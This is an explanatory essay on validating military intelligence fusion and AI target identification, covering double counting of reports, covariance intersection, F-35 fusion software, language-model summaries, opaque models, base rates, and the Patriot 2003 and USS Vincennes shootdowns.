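Identification compares an object's outline, speed or radio emissions with stored examples. The output is usually a label and a confidence figure, which leaves out the other possibilities. An enemy can exploit this. *Validation of Information Fusion* (2016), which discusses software for estimating an enemy's situation in battle, warns that an opponent can hide some real information and expose some false information to steer the system towards partly predictable errors. For instance, an inflatable launcher with metal reflectors might fool both a camera and a radar. The two sensors work on different principles, but the same decoy would cause both errors.

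The merged picture also draws on databases. When software matches a new satellite image of the clinic to the old barracks record, the merged record may carry today's date as "last observed". That date is correct for the building, but the last evidence of soldiers there is five years old. Disconnected databases, which also contributed to the strike on Minab in Iran, make this error harder to catch because a correction in one may never reach another.

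Written reports lose a lot when software converts them into database fields. "A villager thought he saw soldiers there in the spring" can become "military, spring". The entry omits the villager, his doubt, and any sign of whether the report's author had other evidence or had heard about the soldiers from someone who watched the drone video.

### One video counted twice

Bayes' rule shows how much damage a hidden connection of this kind can do. It is easiest to use with odds. If staff think there is a 20% chance that the warehouse is a military site, the odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. A report favours "military" by 6 to 1 if it is six times as likely to appear when the site is military as when it is civilian. To update the odds, one multiplies:

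odds after the report = odds before it × strength of the report

The first report turns odds of 1 to 4 into 6 to 4, which is a probability of 60%. A second report of the same strength turns 6 to 4 into 36 to 4, or 9 to 1, which is 90%.

But the second multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent given the site's true use. Among military sites, receiving the first report must not make the second more likely, and the same must hold among civilian sites. Suppose the first report came from a detection model that processed a drone video, and the second from a database that had stored the model's output under another name. The second report then adds no evidence, and the probability that the site is military is still 60%. If a commander has ten such sites on her list, about four would be civilian, whereas 90% would imply about one.

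Many real cases fall in between. If the second report came from an analyst who watched the same video, it would add something, because she might have caught a mistake by the model, but it would add less than an independent report, because she saw the same blurred pixels. The correct multiplier is the strength of her report given the first one. If that were 2 to 1, the odds would be 3 to 1 and the probability 75%. Usually nobody has measured this figure, and software that multiplies by six anyway in effect treats the two reports as independent.

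### Reports that travel in circles

Networks can duplicate a report without anyone intending it. Suppose a brigade sends its estimate of the warehouse to a division, which merges it into its own picture and shares that with an allied headquarters. The allies then pass their picture back to the brigade, where it appears to be a report from a new source. If the brigade's software counts it as independent, the odds rise again. Three reports of 6 to 1, all derived from one video, give a probability of 98%, and a fourth raises it above 99%, although no sensor has observed the warehouse again.

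Engineers call counting the same information twice "data incest". *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) traces it to loops in the exchange of information, where one person's opinion reaches another by two routes. According to *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019), the whole network eventually becomes overconfident and wrong if systems don't account for the information they already share.

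Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024) explain in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* why the obvious remedy, recording which sensor contributed what, soon becomes impossible in a large network, where participants exchange processed estimates in every direction. Some methods track the shared information exactly and recover the answer a single central computer would have reached. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion* describes them as straightforward when the network is shaped like a tree or when every member is linked to every other. A coalition that adds and loses headquarters during a campaign is unlikely to stay in either shape.

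Reports can also be connected without any loop. If two systems use the same outdated map, or the same assumptions about how vehicles move, their errors will tend to coincide.

### Covariance intersection and its price

Double counting affects positions as well as identities. Suppose two headquarters each report a launcher's position with a typical error of 100 metres. If their errors are independent, combining the reports reduces the error to about 71 metres. If one report is a copy of the other, the error is still 100 metres, and it would be wrong to state it as 71. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) works through the same case using variance, the square of the typical error. Treating two copies as independent halves the calculated variance even though no new information has arrived.

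Covariance intersection is a cautious way to combine estimates when nobody knows how they are connected. The ordinary formula for independent reports adds up the precision of each, where precision is one divided by the variance:

1/V = 1/V₁ + 1/V₂

Covariance intersection gives the two reports weights that add up to one:

1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂

The method counts two copies of a report as one. If two reports each have a stated error of 100 metres, the combined error is also 100 metres, whatever weight each report is given. Forsling and colleagues set out the method's guarantee that it never understates the combined error, however the reports are connected. The guarantee holds only if no report understates its own error. A radar report that is off by 900 metres but has a stated error of 50 metres will still make the combined report misleading.

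The method loses precision when the reports really were independent, leaving the error at 100 metres when it could have been 71. If one report is simply better, the method may keep it and ignore the other, as it does in a one-dimensional example by Forsling and colleagues. *State Estimation* (2026) calls the results pessimistic because the method cannot use whatever independent information the reports contain.

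The loss is smaller when sensors have different weaknesses. Suppose one sensor's error is 10 metres along a road and 100 metres across it, and a second sensor's is the reverse. If the errors are independent, the right combined error is about 10 metres in both directions. Covariance intersection gives about 14, which is still far better than 100.

A supplier can't avoid this trade-off with better mathematics alone. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method can guarantee a tighter limit on the error when combining two estimates whose connection is completely unknown. With three or more estimates, better methods may exist. A supplier who promises both full precision and full protection against double counting must therefore know something about where the data came from, and can be asked what that is.

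Engineers can apply the same caution to identities. If two headquarters each give a 60% probability that the warehouse is a launcher site, a cautious rule averages their odds and leaves the figure at 60%. If their evidence was independent, the right figure was 90%, and a real launcher site may not get attention soon enough. Whether that is worse than bombing a clinic depends on the decision being made. An engineer who chose one rule for every purpose has already made part of the judgement that the validator is supposed to make.

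### Conflict that disappears in the average

Suppose two sensors each have a typical error of 100 metres, and one places a vehicle at kilometre 2 of a road while the other places it at kilometre 3. Either at least one sensor is badly wrong or there are two vehicles. The ordinary formula still puts the vehicle at kilometre 2.5 with an error of 71 metres. It would give the same error if both sensors had reported kilometre 2.5, because it calculates the combined error only from the sensors' stated errors, not from their readings.

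Software can catch this by comparing the actual gap between the readings with the expected one, a standard test that Gammelli and colleagues describe. Here the gap is 1,000 metres, while two sensors as accurate as stated would typically differ by about 141, so the test would flag the case at once. But software often uses the test to reject outliers. If its existing track is wrong, it may discard the reading that would have corrected it. Double counting makes this more likely because it understates the track's error, so the software rejects good readings that fall outside limits that are too narrow.

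Conflicting reports about a site's identity can cancel out completely. If one report favours "military" by 6 to 1 and an independent report favours "civilian" by 6 to 1, the probability that the site is military returns to 20%, the same as for a site nobody has examined. Staff need a display that distinguishes the two cases, because they should probably send a drone to the unexamined site, whereas they should call the two analysts about the disputed one.

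### Fusion on board the F-35

Pilots have less time than a headquarters to check the data behind the symbols on their displays. The F-35 is a useful example because its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, has published a fairly detailed account of its fusion software. *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (Lemons, Carrington and colleagues, 2018), written entirely by engineers at the company, describes five groups of sensors, including radar, infrared cameras and receivers that pick up other radars. The aircraft also receives tracks and measurements from outside sources over two datalinks.

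As already described, the software checks whether new data belong to an existing track, then updates the object's position, speed and identity. The identity consists of an affiliation, a class and a platform type, with a confidence figure. The aircraft recognises radars using a mission data file, a database of known emitters that specialists prepare before the flight. An error or outdated entry in that file has the same effect as the barracks record had on the map.

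About once a second, the software checks whether each track is accurate and complete enough, and directs sensors to collect more data if it isn't. This spares the pilot a lot of work, but the software won't seek more data on a track that wrongly looks complete. The software also checks whether the evidence meets the pilot's preset rule for declaring an identity under the rules of engagement. Double counting could inflate confidence and satisfy that rule too early.

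F-35s in a group share their tracks over one of the datalinks, along with the tracks' stated errors and the features each identification is based on. This is better than sharing bare labels, because the receiving aircraft has something to check. Lemons and colleagues acknowledge that better accuracy and identification require independent measurements, but they do not explain how the software discounts information that two aircraft already have in common.

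Most public accounts from outside the company cover earlier versions. In 2014 the Pentagon's test director, Michael Gilmore, found that the fusion of information from the aircraft's own sensors and from outside was "still deficient". Business Insider's *The F-35's onboard software system is having even more problems* quotes his report, which also noted false target tracks from the infrared cameras and some steady improvement. *F-35 Continues to Stumble*, by the watchdog group POGO, describes pilots seeing double because of false tracks. The company's engineers partly confirm this. They write that the last few software versions of the development phase were meant to address cluttered displays and that avoiding duplicate tracks had been a challenge.

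Lemons and colleagues cite 20 kills for each loss in a 2017 exercise as evidence of success. That ratio reflects pilots, tactics and stealth as well as fusion, and it comes from simulated combat. It can't show how often the software gave an object the wrong identity.

The laboratory that prepares the mission data files still lacked the equipment to test them fully under demanding conditions, according to the fiscal 2018 *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. The office finished an independent assessment of the aircraft's combat capability in February 2024, but DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for that year says the assessment is classified, so outsiders can't tell how much the fusion has improved. A staff officer with the right clearance should ask for the assessment before relying on the company's account.

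### AI identification in the cockpit

In February 2026, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that it had flown an AI model inside the F-35's fusion system, in a test called Project Overwatch at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The company said this was the first time a tactical AI model had generated an independent identification on a pilot's display in flight. The model resolved ambiguities among emitters, which are sources of radio-frequency signals such as radars and communication systems. The Aviationist's *F-35 Tested with AI-Enhanced Combat Identification Capability* (2026) suggests that the model could help with threats missing from the aircraft's database.

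The company claims that the model improved the pilot's awareness and sped up decisions. Its announcement gives no accuracy figures and doesn't show how the model handled unfamiliar signals. According to The Aviationist, it is unclear whether the tool will be part of the aircraft's current upgrades.

If the AI model and the older identification software both work from the same antenna signals, they are not fully independent, and a pilot who sees them agree is in much the same position as the commander with two reports from one video. Their agreement is still some evidence, because the two programs may fail in different ways, but nobody can say how strong it is without testing both on the same signals.

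Engineers also used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next flight. That speed would be valuable against an enemy who keeps changing radars, but the pilot may fly with a model that has no track record. Any wrong label would become part of the model's training data. Somebody has to judge whether the new version is good enough to fly, and the announcement doesn't identify who did.

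### When a language model writes the summary

A language model that summarises merged reports fuses them again. Suppose it receives a drone unit's report on the warehouse, a division's daily summary that repeats the report, and an allied message that cites the summary. It writes, "Multiple sources indicate military activity at the warehouse." Each document does indicate this, but all three are based on one video. The reader will naturally assume that there were several observers.

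A summary also lacks the stated error that comes with a track. A statistical test can show that a track's stated error is too small, but nobody can run that test on the word "indicate". The model may turn "possibly" into "reportedly", or drop a sentence of dissent because the other documents don't mention it. If staff then save the summary to the same database, the model can use it as one more source for next week's summary, which creates circular reporting within a single headquarters.

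Public claims for these tools, such as the 15-second summary at US Transportation Command, are mainly about speed and staff hours. To judge whether a summary is adequate, a headquarters would need to know how often the tool drops a date or counts one source as several. Staff can measure this by testing the tool on sets of reports whose common origins they already know. They can also require the tool to group reports by original observation before writing, although this works only if the reports still include that information.

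### Questions for the supplier

A staff officer can find out whether a supplier has dealt with these problems without following the mathematics. She should ask for demonstrations on recorded data as well as answers, since a supplier may honestly believe in a safeguard that doesn't work. A simple demonstration is to feed the system the same report under two source names and see whether its confidence rises.

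1. On measurement: how does the system notice that a sensor has drifted out of alignment? Does it use the time of measurement or the time of arrival, and what does it do with reports that come too late?
2. On detection: what falls below the threshold, and can my analysts get it back? Can they tell an area that the sensors searched from one that they never covered?
3. On association: when two tracks cross, does the system keep both possible matches? Does it warn the operator that an identity is older than the crossing?
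4. On movement: how long does a symbol keep moving after the last detection, and which readings did the system reject as outliers during our last exercise?
5. On identification: what does the system do with an object that is missing from its library? How often is it wrong about objects like those in our area, and who outside your company has checked?
6. On combining reports: which reports does the system treat as independent, and on what evidence? If it uses covariance intersection or another cautious rule, how much precision do we lose, and can we change the rule for a particular decision?
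7. On databases and written reports: when a new detection matches an old record, which date does the merged record carry? Can the system trace a written report back to the observation behind it?
8. On summaries: if three documents repeat one observation, will the summary count one source or three? Does the system ever use its own earlier summaries as evidence?

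## Deciding when operators can do without knowledge of the system's internal workings

A staff officer may get good answers to all her questions for the supplier, but she gets them months before the operation. The analyst on the night shift sees only a label and a score, and has perhaps half a minute to consider them. That is too little time for anyone to explain the fusion software, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether the analyst can rely on the label without knowing how the system produced it.

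Soldiers routinely rely on equipment without knowing how it works internally, as pilots do with radar. People disagree about whether this is acceptable when the equipment is a model that even its builders can't fully understand.

### The case for predictable systems

Wood (2024) gives the fullest defence of doing without explanations, in *Explainable AI in the military domain*. Wood, a philosopher, writes mainly about autonomous weapons, but most of his argument also applies to software that informs people. He begins with weapons that contain no AI, such as missiles that home in on radar emissions. A soldier who fires one needs to know when it will work and when it won't. Training can teach her that without teaching her how to design or repair the missile.

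Wood uses the example of a drone mapping a network of tunnels to answer the objection that opaque systems are different because they can surprise their users. Nobody can say in advance what the drone will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels, but the same is true of a soldier sent to map them. The commander needs to know how the drone would behave if it met, say, a flooded passage. Testers can often find this out by flooding a passage, even if they can't follow the drone's calculations.

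Wood also thinks that explanations can do harm. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a model classifies a photograph of a dog and produces heat maps that mark the parts of the image that counted most. The map showing the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map showing the evidence that it is a transverse flute. A user who saw only the husky map would probably feel reassured, although it gives her no reason to be.

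A longer explanation might expose the problem, but an operator in combat has no time to read it and may lack the training to understand it. Wood also worries that a force that treats explainability as a "check box" may move operators between systems as though the explanations could replace experience with each, and may field a system that nobody knows well enough to handle.

Instead, Wood wants "handlers" who train with a particular system over a long period, as soldiers do with combat dogs. A dog's mind is opaque, yet its handler can usually predict what it will do better than an animal psychologist who understands dogs in general. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his dog, Buddy, including one for when Buddy thinks there might be food and one for when he knows there is and wants to get to it before Wood can stop him. The second is faster and more frantic, but a stranger couldn't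 recognize it from that description without knowing how fast Buddy normally sniffs.

Wood thinks explanations help engineers a great deal, both in designing a system and in finding out why it has gone wrong. He expects them to help users a little at best, and only if the teamwork is already good.

### What a dog handler has and an analyst lacks

The comparison with dogs is persuasive about opacity, but it assumes several conditions that military intelligence often lacks, including feedback. A handler sees whether the dog finds anything in each search, while an analyst who confirms forty labels in a shift may never learn which of the vehicles were launchers. Without that feedback, practice will make her faster and more comfortable with the system, but she can't learn from it when the system is wrong.

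A dog also works with one handler and remains the same animal, whereas a supplier can install one model in fifty headquarters, where it will make the same mistake on the same day, and can replace it overnight under the same name. The handler usually stands next to the dog, but the commander receives a label from a system that somebody else operates. If an analyst has learned to distrust the model in fog, the commander needs to know about her doubt when receiving the label.

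Wood's historical example is the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 after its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. All 290 people on board died. Wood blames poor teamwork between the crew, their combat system and other units, and he is probably right that teaching the crew how the system worked internally would not have saved the aircraft. But according to the account he quotes, overconfidence in the system was also a cause, and long practice with a machine can increase overconfidence as well as reduce it.

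### Grey boxes and the power to overrule

Koch (2024), chief scientist at the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, accepts a similar degree of opacity, but for different reasons. Explainable AI techniques can sometimes turn an opaque model, or black box, into a "grey box", which people partly understand. Koch thinks that armed forces can't do without such systems, and he calls full explainability "an unfulfillable promise".

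Koch proposes moving some of the responsibility to an earlier stage. He expects systems will have to make certain combat decisions automatically. People outside the cockpit must then consciously decide whether to use such a system and how to design it, and must take responsibility for both decisions. They settle the ethical trade-offs when they set the system's parameters before the mission. The operator can still overrule it, an option Koch calls a situation-dependent "nevertheless".

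Suppose a planning staff sets a parameter so that a system can treat someone as a combatant only when its estimated probability is at least 98%. Koch (2022) points out in *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems* that such a setting might imply that attacking two civilians in every hundred attacks is acceptable. The officer who chose 98% can at least be identified and give her reasons, but she chose it for every later case, before anyone knew where the system would operate or how accurate its probabilities would be there.

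The operator's "nevertheless" is supposed to cover those cases. It gives her control, but she also needs reasons to use it, and a symbol alone gives her none. Koch's demonstrator is an attempt to provide those reasons.

The demonstrator belongs to the Future Combat Air System, a European programme in which uncrewed aircraft called remote carriers are to accompany crewed jets. In the scenario, which Koch's group developed with German air force officers, remote carriers fly ahead and use cameras and radio receivers to find enemy air defences. The user plays the operator of one carrier's sensors and has to detect, identify and track vehicles, once with AI support and once without, so that the two can be compared.

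When the support is on, the software highlights vehicles and labels each with a type and a level of certainty. For each vehicle, the operator can open a confirmation dialogue that shows a magnified image with the features the model recognised. It also shows which sensor was decisive for a hostile classification and gives a confidence level for each kind of sensor. She can also request a check against the rules of engagement, as far as fixed software rules can perform one. Koch calls this "reflective" assistance because it is meant to stop soldiers from confirming a recommendation without assessing it themselves.

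This gives the operator more explanation than Wood would. The magnified image may be the most useful part, since it lets the operator look at the vehicle herself without knowing how the model works. The rules check is riskier. Koch accepts that software can't currently judge proportionality, so a message that the rules are satisfied would cover only the rules that are easier to check, and a tired operator might read it as approval of the whole attack.

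The dialogue is also optional, and an operator in a hurry may not open it. Koch's 2022 paper describes a design and reports no results, while his 2024 essay draws on continuing discussions. The comparison with and without AI could show whether the dialogue helps people catch errors, but until someone publishes that comparison, the demonstrator shows only that engineers can build the dialogue.

### The legal case against fully opaque systems

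*Algorithmic fog of war* argues that using fully opaque AI could break the law of armed conflict. The article covers physical weapons and excludes purely digital systems for tactical decisions, so applying its argument to intelligence software goes beyond its scope. This extension is fairly natural, because people have a duty to verify targets whatever software they use.

Before a weapon enters service, a state has to satisfy itself that the weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians. Testers can't try every situation, and they can't easily see whether an opaque model has learned to rely on the right features. A model might, for example, have learned to recognise launchers by the tyre tracks beside them, in which case it would pass every test in the desert but fail on a paved road. The article compares the assessment to an exam in which students have to give reasons for their answers.

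The rules on precautions and proportionality refer to harm that an attacker "may expect", so a commander has to foresee roughly what will happen during an operation. After an unlawful attack, the state has to prevent a repetition. It can't do that reliably if no one can establish the cause, and the same fault may be in every other copy of the software.

Opacity also makes it harder to blame anyone. International criminal law generally requires that the accused knew what would result, and the user of an unpredictable system can often say truthfully that he didn't. The article illustrates this with Coscia, an American trader convicted of using an algorithm to place false orders. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked his programmers for an algorithm that would do this. If he had only set a learning program to maximise profit, and it had started placing false orders without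 being instructed to, his intent would have been much harder to prove, so opacity can protect people who choose to know little about their systems.

The argument about foresight is the weakest of these, because testing can provide foresight without any understanding of the mechanism. If 2% of a type of shell fail to explode and no one knows why, a commander can still plan for that failure rate. The article itself accepts that the law doesn't require perfect accuracy and that an isolated malfunction doesn't make a weapon unlawful.

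The argument about investigation is harder to answer. Intelligence software has an advantage over a missile here because it survives the strike. If the unit has kept the image and the exact version of the model, engineers can erase the tyre tracks, run the model again and see whether the label changes. This makes the system somewhat less opaque. If the unit has kept neither, investigators have very little to work with.

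### Where the two sides really disagree

The article argues that it is unrealistic to expect commanders to understand algorithms when lives are at stake, and suggests that they need to know how changes in the situation affect what the system does. It argues that interpretability belongs mainly in design and testing. Wood says much the same on both points.

Wood would let a force use a model that its own engineers can't interpret, provided the model has been tested hard and its handlers are practised. But according to the article, a fully opaque model probably fails the legal test. For a headquarters, the question is whether the model owner, or anyone she can call, can investigate a bad output. If nobody can, the only remedy for a repeated error is to withdraw the model, and someone should have the authority to do that.

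Another argument for tolerating opaque systems is that human judgement isn't transparent either. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019), written by a military lawyer, describes an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed women. Sometimes the experimenter secretly swapped the pictures before asking them to explain their choice. They noticed only 25% of the swaps, and otherwise gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Kovite concludes that explainable AI might prove easier to correct than people. The husky and flute examples are a reason for caution, since a machine's explanation can be just as detached from the real cause.

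Another of Kovite's examples suggests asking what an operator can judge without knowing how a system works inside, rather than whose mind is more transparent. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to report the warning as genuine. He later explained that a real attack would hardly consist of five missiles, the system was new, the message had passed its verification checks suspiciously quickly, and ground radars had found nothing. Kovite suspects that a gut feeling mattered more, but these were good reasons, and Petrov could have had nearly all of them without knowing the system's internal workings.

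### The same detector in two districts

Some errors would escape even an operator who understood the detector perfectly. Take again a detector that flags 90% of real targets and wrongly flags 5% of other objects. If *p* is the proportion of objects that are targets, then:

share of alerts that are right = 0.90*p* ÷ (0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

A unit uses the detector first near the front, where 30% of the vehicles are targets, and then in a rear district, where 1% are. For every 1,000 vehicles it can expect roughly the following:

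| | Front: 30% are targets | Rear: 1% are targets |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 300 | 10 |
| Real targets flagged | 270 | 9 |
| Other vehicles wrongly flagged | 35 | about 50 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 89% | 15% |
| Real targets missed | 30 | 1 |

Nothing inside the detector has changed. It would pass the same laboratory test on both days, and an engineer who inspected every number in the model would find no fault. But an analyst who learned at the front that nine alerts in ten were right would now be wrong about most of them. Wood highly values familiarity with the system, but hers was limited to how it performed in one place.

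Explanations might help the operator a little. If each alert came with a close-up, she could reject some of the farm lorries mistaken for launchers. But she could not learn from the model's workings that launchers are rare in this district.

A better detector could make up for the difference, but to get back to 89% in the rear district, its rate of false flags would have to fall from 5% to about 0.12%. Even if it made no false flags in testing, testers would have to show it about 2,500 harmless vehicles to rule out a higher rate with the usual 95% confidence.

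The unit gets one warning without examining the detector's internal workings, because the detector now flags about 59 vehicles in every 1,000 instead of 305. Staff who know both error rates can use the new figure to estimate that about 1% of the vehicles are targets. But this estimate depends heavily on the false-flag rate. If the true rate in this district were 6%, the detector would produce 60 alerts per 1,000 vehicles even with no targets there.

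### Four conditions for leaving the workings out

Knowing how a system works would help an operator in several ways. She could predict how it will behave in a new situation, recognise a mistake, judge whether a second report adds anything, and realise when her experience has gone out of date. She can do without this knowledge if something else does those jobs. Abstraction is therefore reasonably safe when:

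1. testers have tried the system in conditions like the present ones;
2. errors become visible before they do serious harm;
3. an independent check exists, and someone uses it;
4. neither the system nor its data has changed since the tests.

Each condition can fail without any visible change on the operator's screen.

#### The test record matches present conditions

An experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles shows that a small change in conditions can make a system much less accurate. Major General Daniel Simpson described the program in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. It had worked well when the sensor viewed one missile at a slant. When testers gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although it estimated its accuracy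 at 90%.

Simpson was describing a test, though later accounts can make it sound like a failure in combat. Military Times, for example, dates the case to 2021 and refers to "real conditions". The 90% was the program's confidence in its own results, not a measured success rate. Simpson's figures were approximate, and the article doesn't report how many images they were based on.

The case is still alarming for anyone who relies on confidence scores. An operator who took the 90% at face value would expect 10 mistakes in 100 detections, but about 75 would be wrong. Accepting only detections above 85% might have removed very few of the errors. She could have been suspicious without understanding the model, as long as she knew that its training images were taken from an oblique angle and the current ones from overhead. Simpson blamed the failure on unsuitable training data rather than the algorithm.

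New terrain causes the same problem. A model tested on launchers in open desert has no track record with launchers under pine trees, and staff may not notice the gap if the test report gives only an overall accuracy percentage.

Rare targets are harder still, because there may be no adequate record to match. The Defense One article notes that pictures of pedestrians are much easier to collect than pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles. Suppose testers have only ten examples of a new launcher and the model finds all ten. A model that finds 74% of such launchers would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty, so the test shows little more than that the model is better than guessing. Developers can add artificial images, but these may not show how the real launcher looks on a muddy road.

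#### Errors show in time

Operators need to understand far less about how a model works when they use it to send drones to look at things than when they use it to order air strikes, even if the model and its accuracy are the same. If the model mislabels a water tanker and a drone goes to look, operators discover the mistake within minutes and have wasted some fuel, whereas after an air strike they discover it only once the tanker is on fire.

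Limiting the task helps because people can then recognise a strange result. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force leader named Cropsey argues for narrow uses of AI in which operators keep "a fairly good intuition" of what results should look like. A logistics officer will notice if the software sends 4,000 tonnes of fuel to a company of 100 soldiers. It is much harder to have an intuition about which of 200 buildings is a command post.

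Missed targets are the hardest errors to find because an undetected launcher produces no alert to check. Staff who follow up only the alerts will gradually build a record of false alarms but learn almost nothing about misses. An effective remedy is a weekly check of a random sample of the images in which the model found nothing. At the rear-district rate, the reviewer would need to look at around 940 unflagged vehicles to find one missed launcher, so small units may have to pool their results.

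Time pressure also makes this condition harder to meet. An analyst may well spot an error if she has ten minutes to study the image, but she effectively can't if she has only ten seconds.

#### An independent check exists

In the rear district, only 15% of alerts are right. If a second sensor with the same error rates also flags the vehicle, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the chance that the alert is right rises to 77%. But if operators require both sensors to agree, they miss about two of the ten launchers instead of one. If the second report is only a copy of the first, the chance stays at 15%.

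An enemy can make the check less reliable with decoys like the inflatable launcher, which might fool both a camera and a radar. Suppose he places 20 of them in the district, each good enough to fool either sensor 90% of the time. Only about 30% of the vehicles that both sensors identify as launchers would then be real. A check the enemy hasn't thought of, such as a report on where the crews sleep, is more useful than a third sensor of a kind he has prepared for.

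Some targeting experts hope that automatically checking buildings against public information from services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

Human checks can fail in the same way as technical ones. In 2015 American forces attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for a nearby building. Kovite recounts that an aircrew member asked whether the people outside might be civilians. The person on the ground replied that those people were hostile because the Taliban controlled the compound, repeating the belief that the question was supposed to test.

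#### The system and its data have not changed

Suppliers usually describe an update as an improvement, but an update that raises average accuracy can still make a model worse for some units. A model might be right on 810 of 900 daytime images and 85 of 100 night images, or 89.5% overall. If the next version is right on 855 daytime images and 60 night images, overall accuracy rises to 91.5%, but a unit that works at night sees accuracy fall from 85% to 60%.

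Something similar happened with Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, reported that a new version of Patriot's software performed better against some threats in tests and worse against others. Information about which threats it handles less well is classified. A crew without access to that information would carry over its old habits, some of which would be wrong for the new software.

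Changes in data are easier to miss because the version number stays the same. A contractor may add a new satellite to the feed, or staff may load an old building database after a server fails. The model owner can catch some of these changes by running the same few hundred images through the system each week and comparing both the individual answers and the total. This takes little time and works even on a completely opaque model.

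### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. The system had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which attacks radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Hawley's study for the Army Research Laboratory, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), these were two of the 11 engagements American Patriot units carried out in the campaign. The other nine were against ballistic missiles.

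The summary of an official inquiry by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, gives figures that illustrate a real base-rate problem. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio the board puts at 4,000 to 1. Patriot also wrongly engaged two friendly aircraft. Those two errors amount to only one in about 20,500 sorties, but they make up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements, which is the more relevant figure for an operator about to fire.

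The board found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that crews had been trained to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attacks the designers had prepared for, but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles. Developers didn't fully fix the problem, and the crews' training and procedures didn't cover it.

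The independent checks were also weak. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio signal so that air defences can recognise them. The board found that this system performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. In principle, a battery could also ask other units what they saw, but the links were so limited that it could be "very much alone".

The crews' work had changed more slowly, over some 25 years, as engineers added automation and operators went from controlling the system by hand to supervising it. Their training didn't keep up. The Army conceded in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that for 12 years officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley describes drills that rewarded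 routine, in a culture of reacting quickly and "trusting the system without question".

These crews had practised with their machine for years, so practice alone is not the safeguard Wood is looking for. He could reasonably reply that rote drill isn't what he means by teamwork, and Hawley's evidence supports him on that. It also supports the view that operators can do without knowledge of the system's internal workings. The crews needed to know that the software sometimes mistook aircraft for missiles, and to practise what to do when that might be happening, but they didn't need to learn the classification code.

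Both inquiries recommended changes in training and more human control over firing decisions. Neither fully explains the shootdowns. The board says there was often too little data to establish exact causes, and Hawley warns against putting too much blame on the operators, who largely did what the Army had trained them to do.

### Putting the limits in writing

*Algorithmic fog of war* notes that a legal review can accept a weapon conditionally, with instructions on when and how to use it. A headquarters can do the same for a detector. For example, the model owner's instructions might let analysts rely on the "launcher" label when choosing where to send a drone, but only with the current software version and for overhead images of open country taken by day. To nominate a strike, analysts would also need data from a second sensor and someone to examine the image. The permission would end with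 any update, or when the number of alerts per 1,000 vehicles moves outside a stated range.

An analyst can follow a rule against relying on a model's labels at night without knowing anything about neural networks. She can't be expected to remember such limits for a dozen models, though, so the software should apply them where it can, for instance by withholding the label from night images. But if a launcher appears at night and is about to fire, the commander may want the label anyway, and may be right to use it. The software should then show the label only on request, with a warning that nobody has tested the model at night, so that the commander knows how little to rely on it before deciding.

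## What the screen must show the person who judges

A warning that nobody has tested a model at night helps the commander only if it appears on her screen, and the same is true of nearly everything else she needs to judge a piece of intelligence. A poor human-machine interface (the displays, alerts and controls through which a person reads and directs a system) can ruin good intelligence as badly as a faulty sensor can. The US Navy learned this in 1988 from a combat system that had tracked its target correctly.

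### Correct data on the USS Vincennes

The displays on the Vincennes also contributed to the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655, which Wood treats as a failure of teamwork. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner from take-off, and its tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. Yet in the half-minute before he decided to fire, Captain William Rogers heard that it was descending towards his ship. Several crew members later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the airliner was at that height only as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile struck.

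Rogers and his senior officers relied on four screens, each 42 inches square, that showed an aircraft's position, course, speed and identity. Operators could add a label of up to 24 characters, but the screens could not show altitude in real time. Real-time altitude appeared only in a text readout on individual consoles. The sailor who kept reporting a descent had one of these readouts, and investigators never fully explained his error. They thought he might have unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, or confused altitude with range. The captain's air-warfare adviser also had a readout in front of him, but he passed on the report without checking it.

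Another display problem probably led the crew to label the aircraft a fighter. Military aircraft can answer a coded radio query with a type of reply that airliners don't use. An operator selected the airliner on his console as it left the airport, but the equipment kept listening for replies from the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. A military aircraft on the ground there probably sent the reply that the operator took to be the airliner's. If the display had shown where the reply came from, he might have noticed the mistake.

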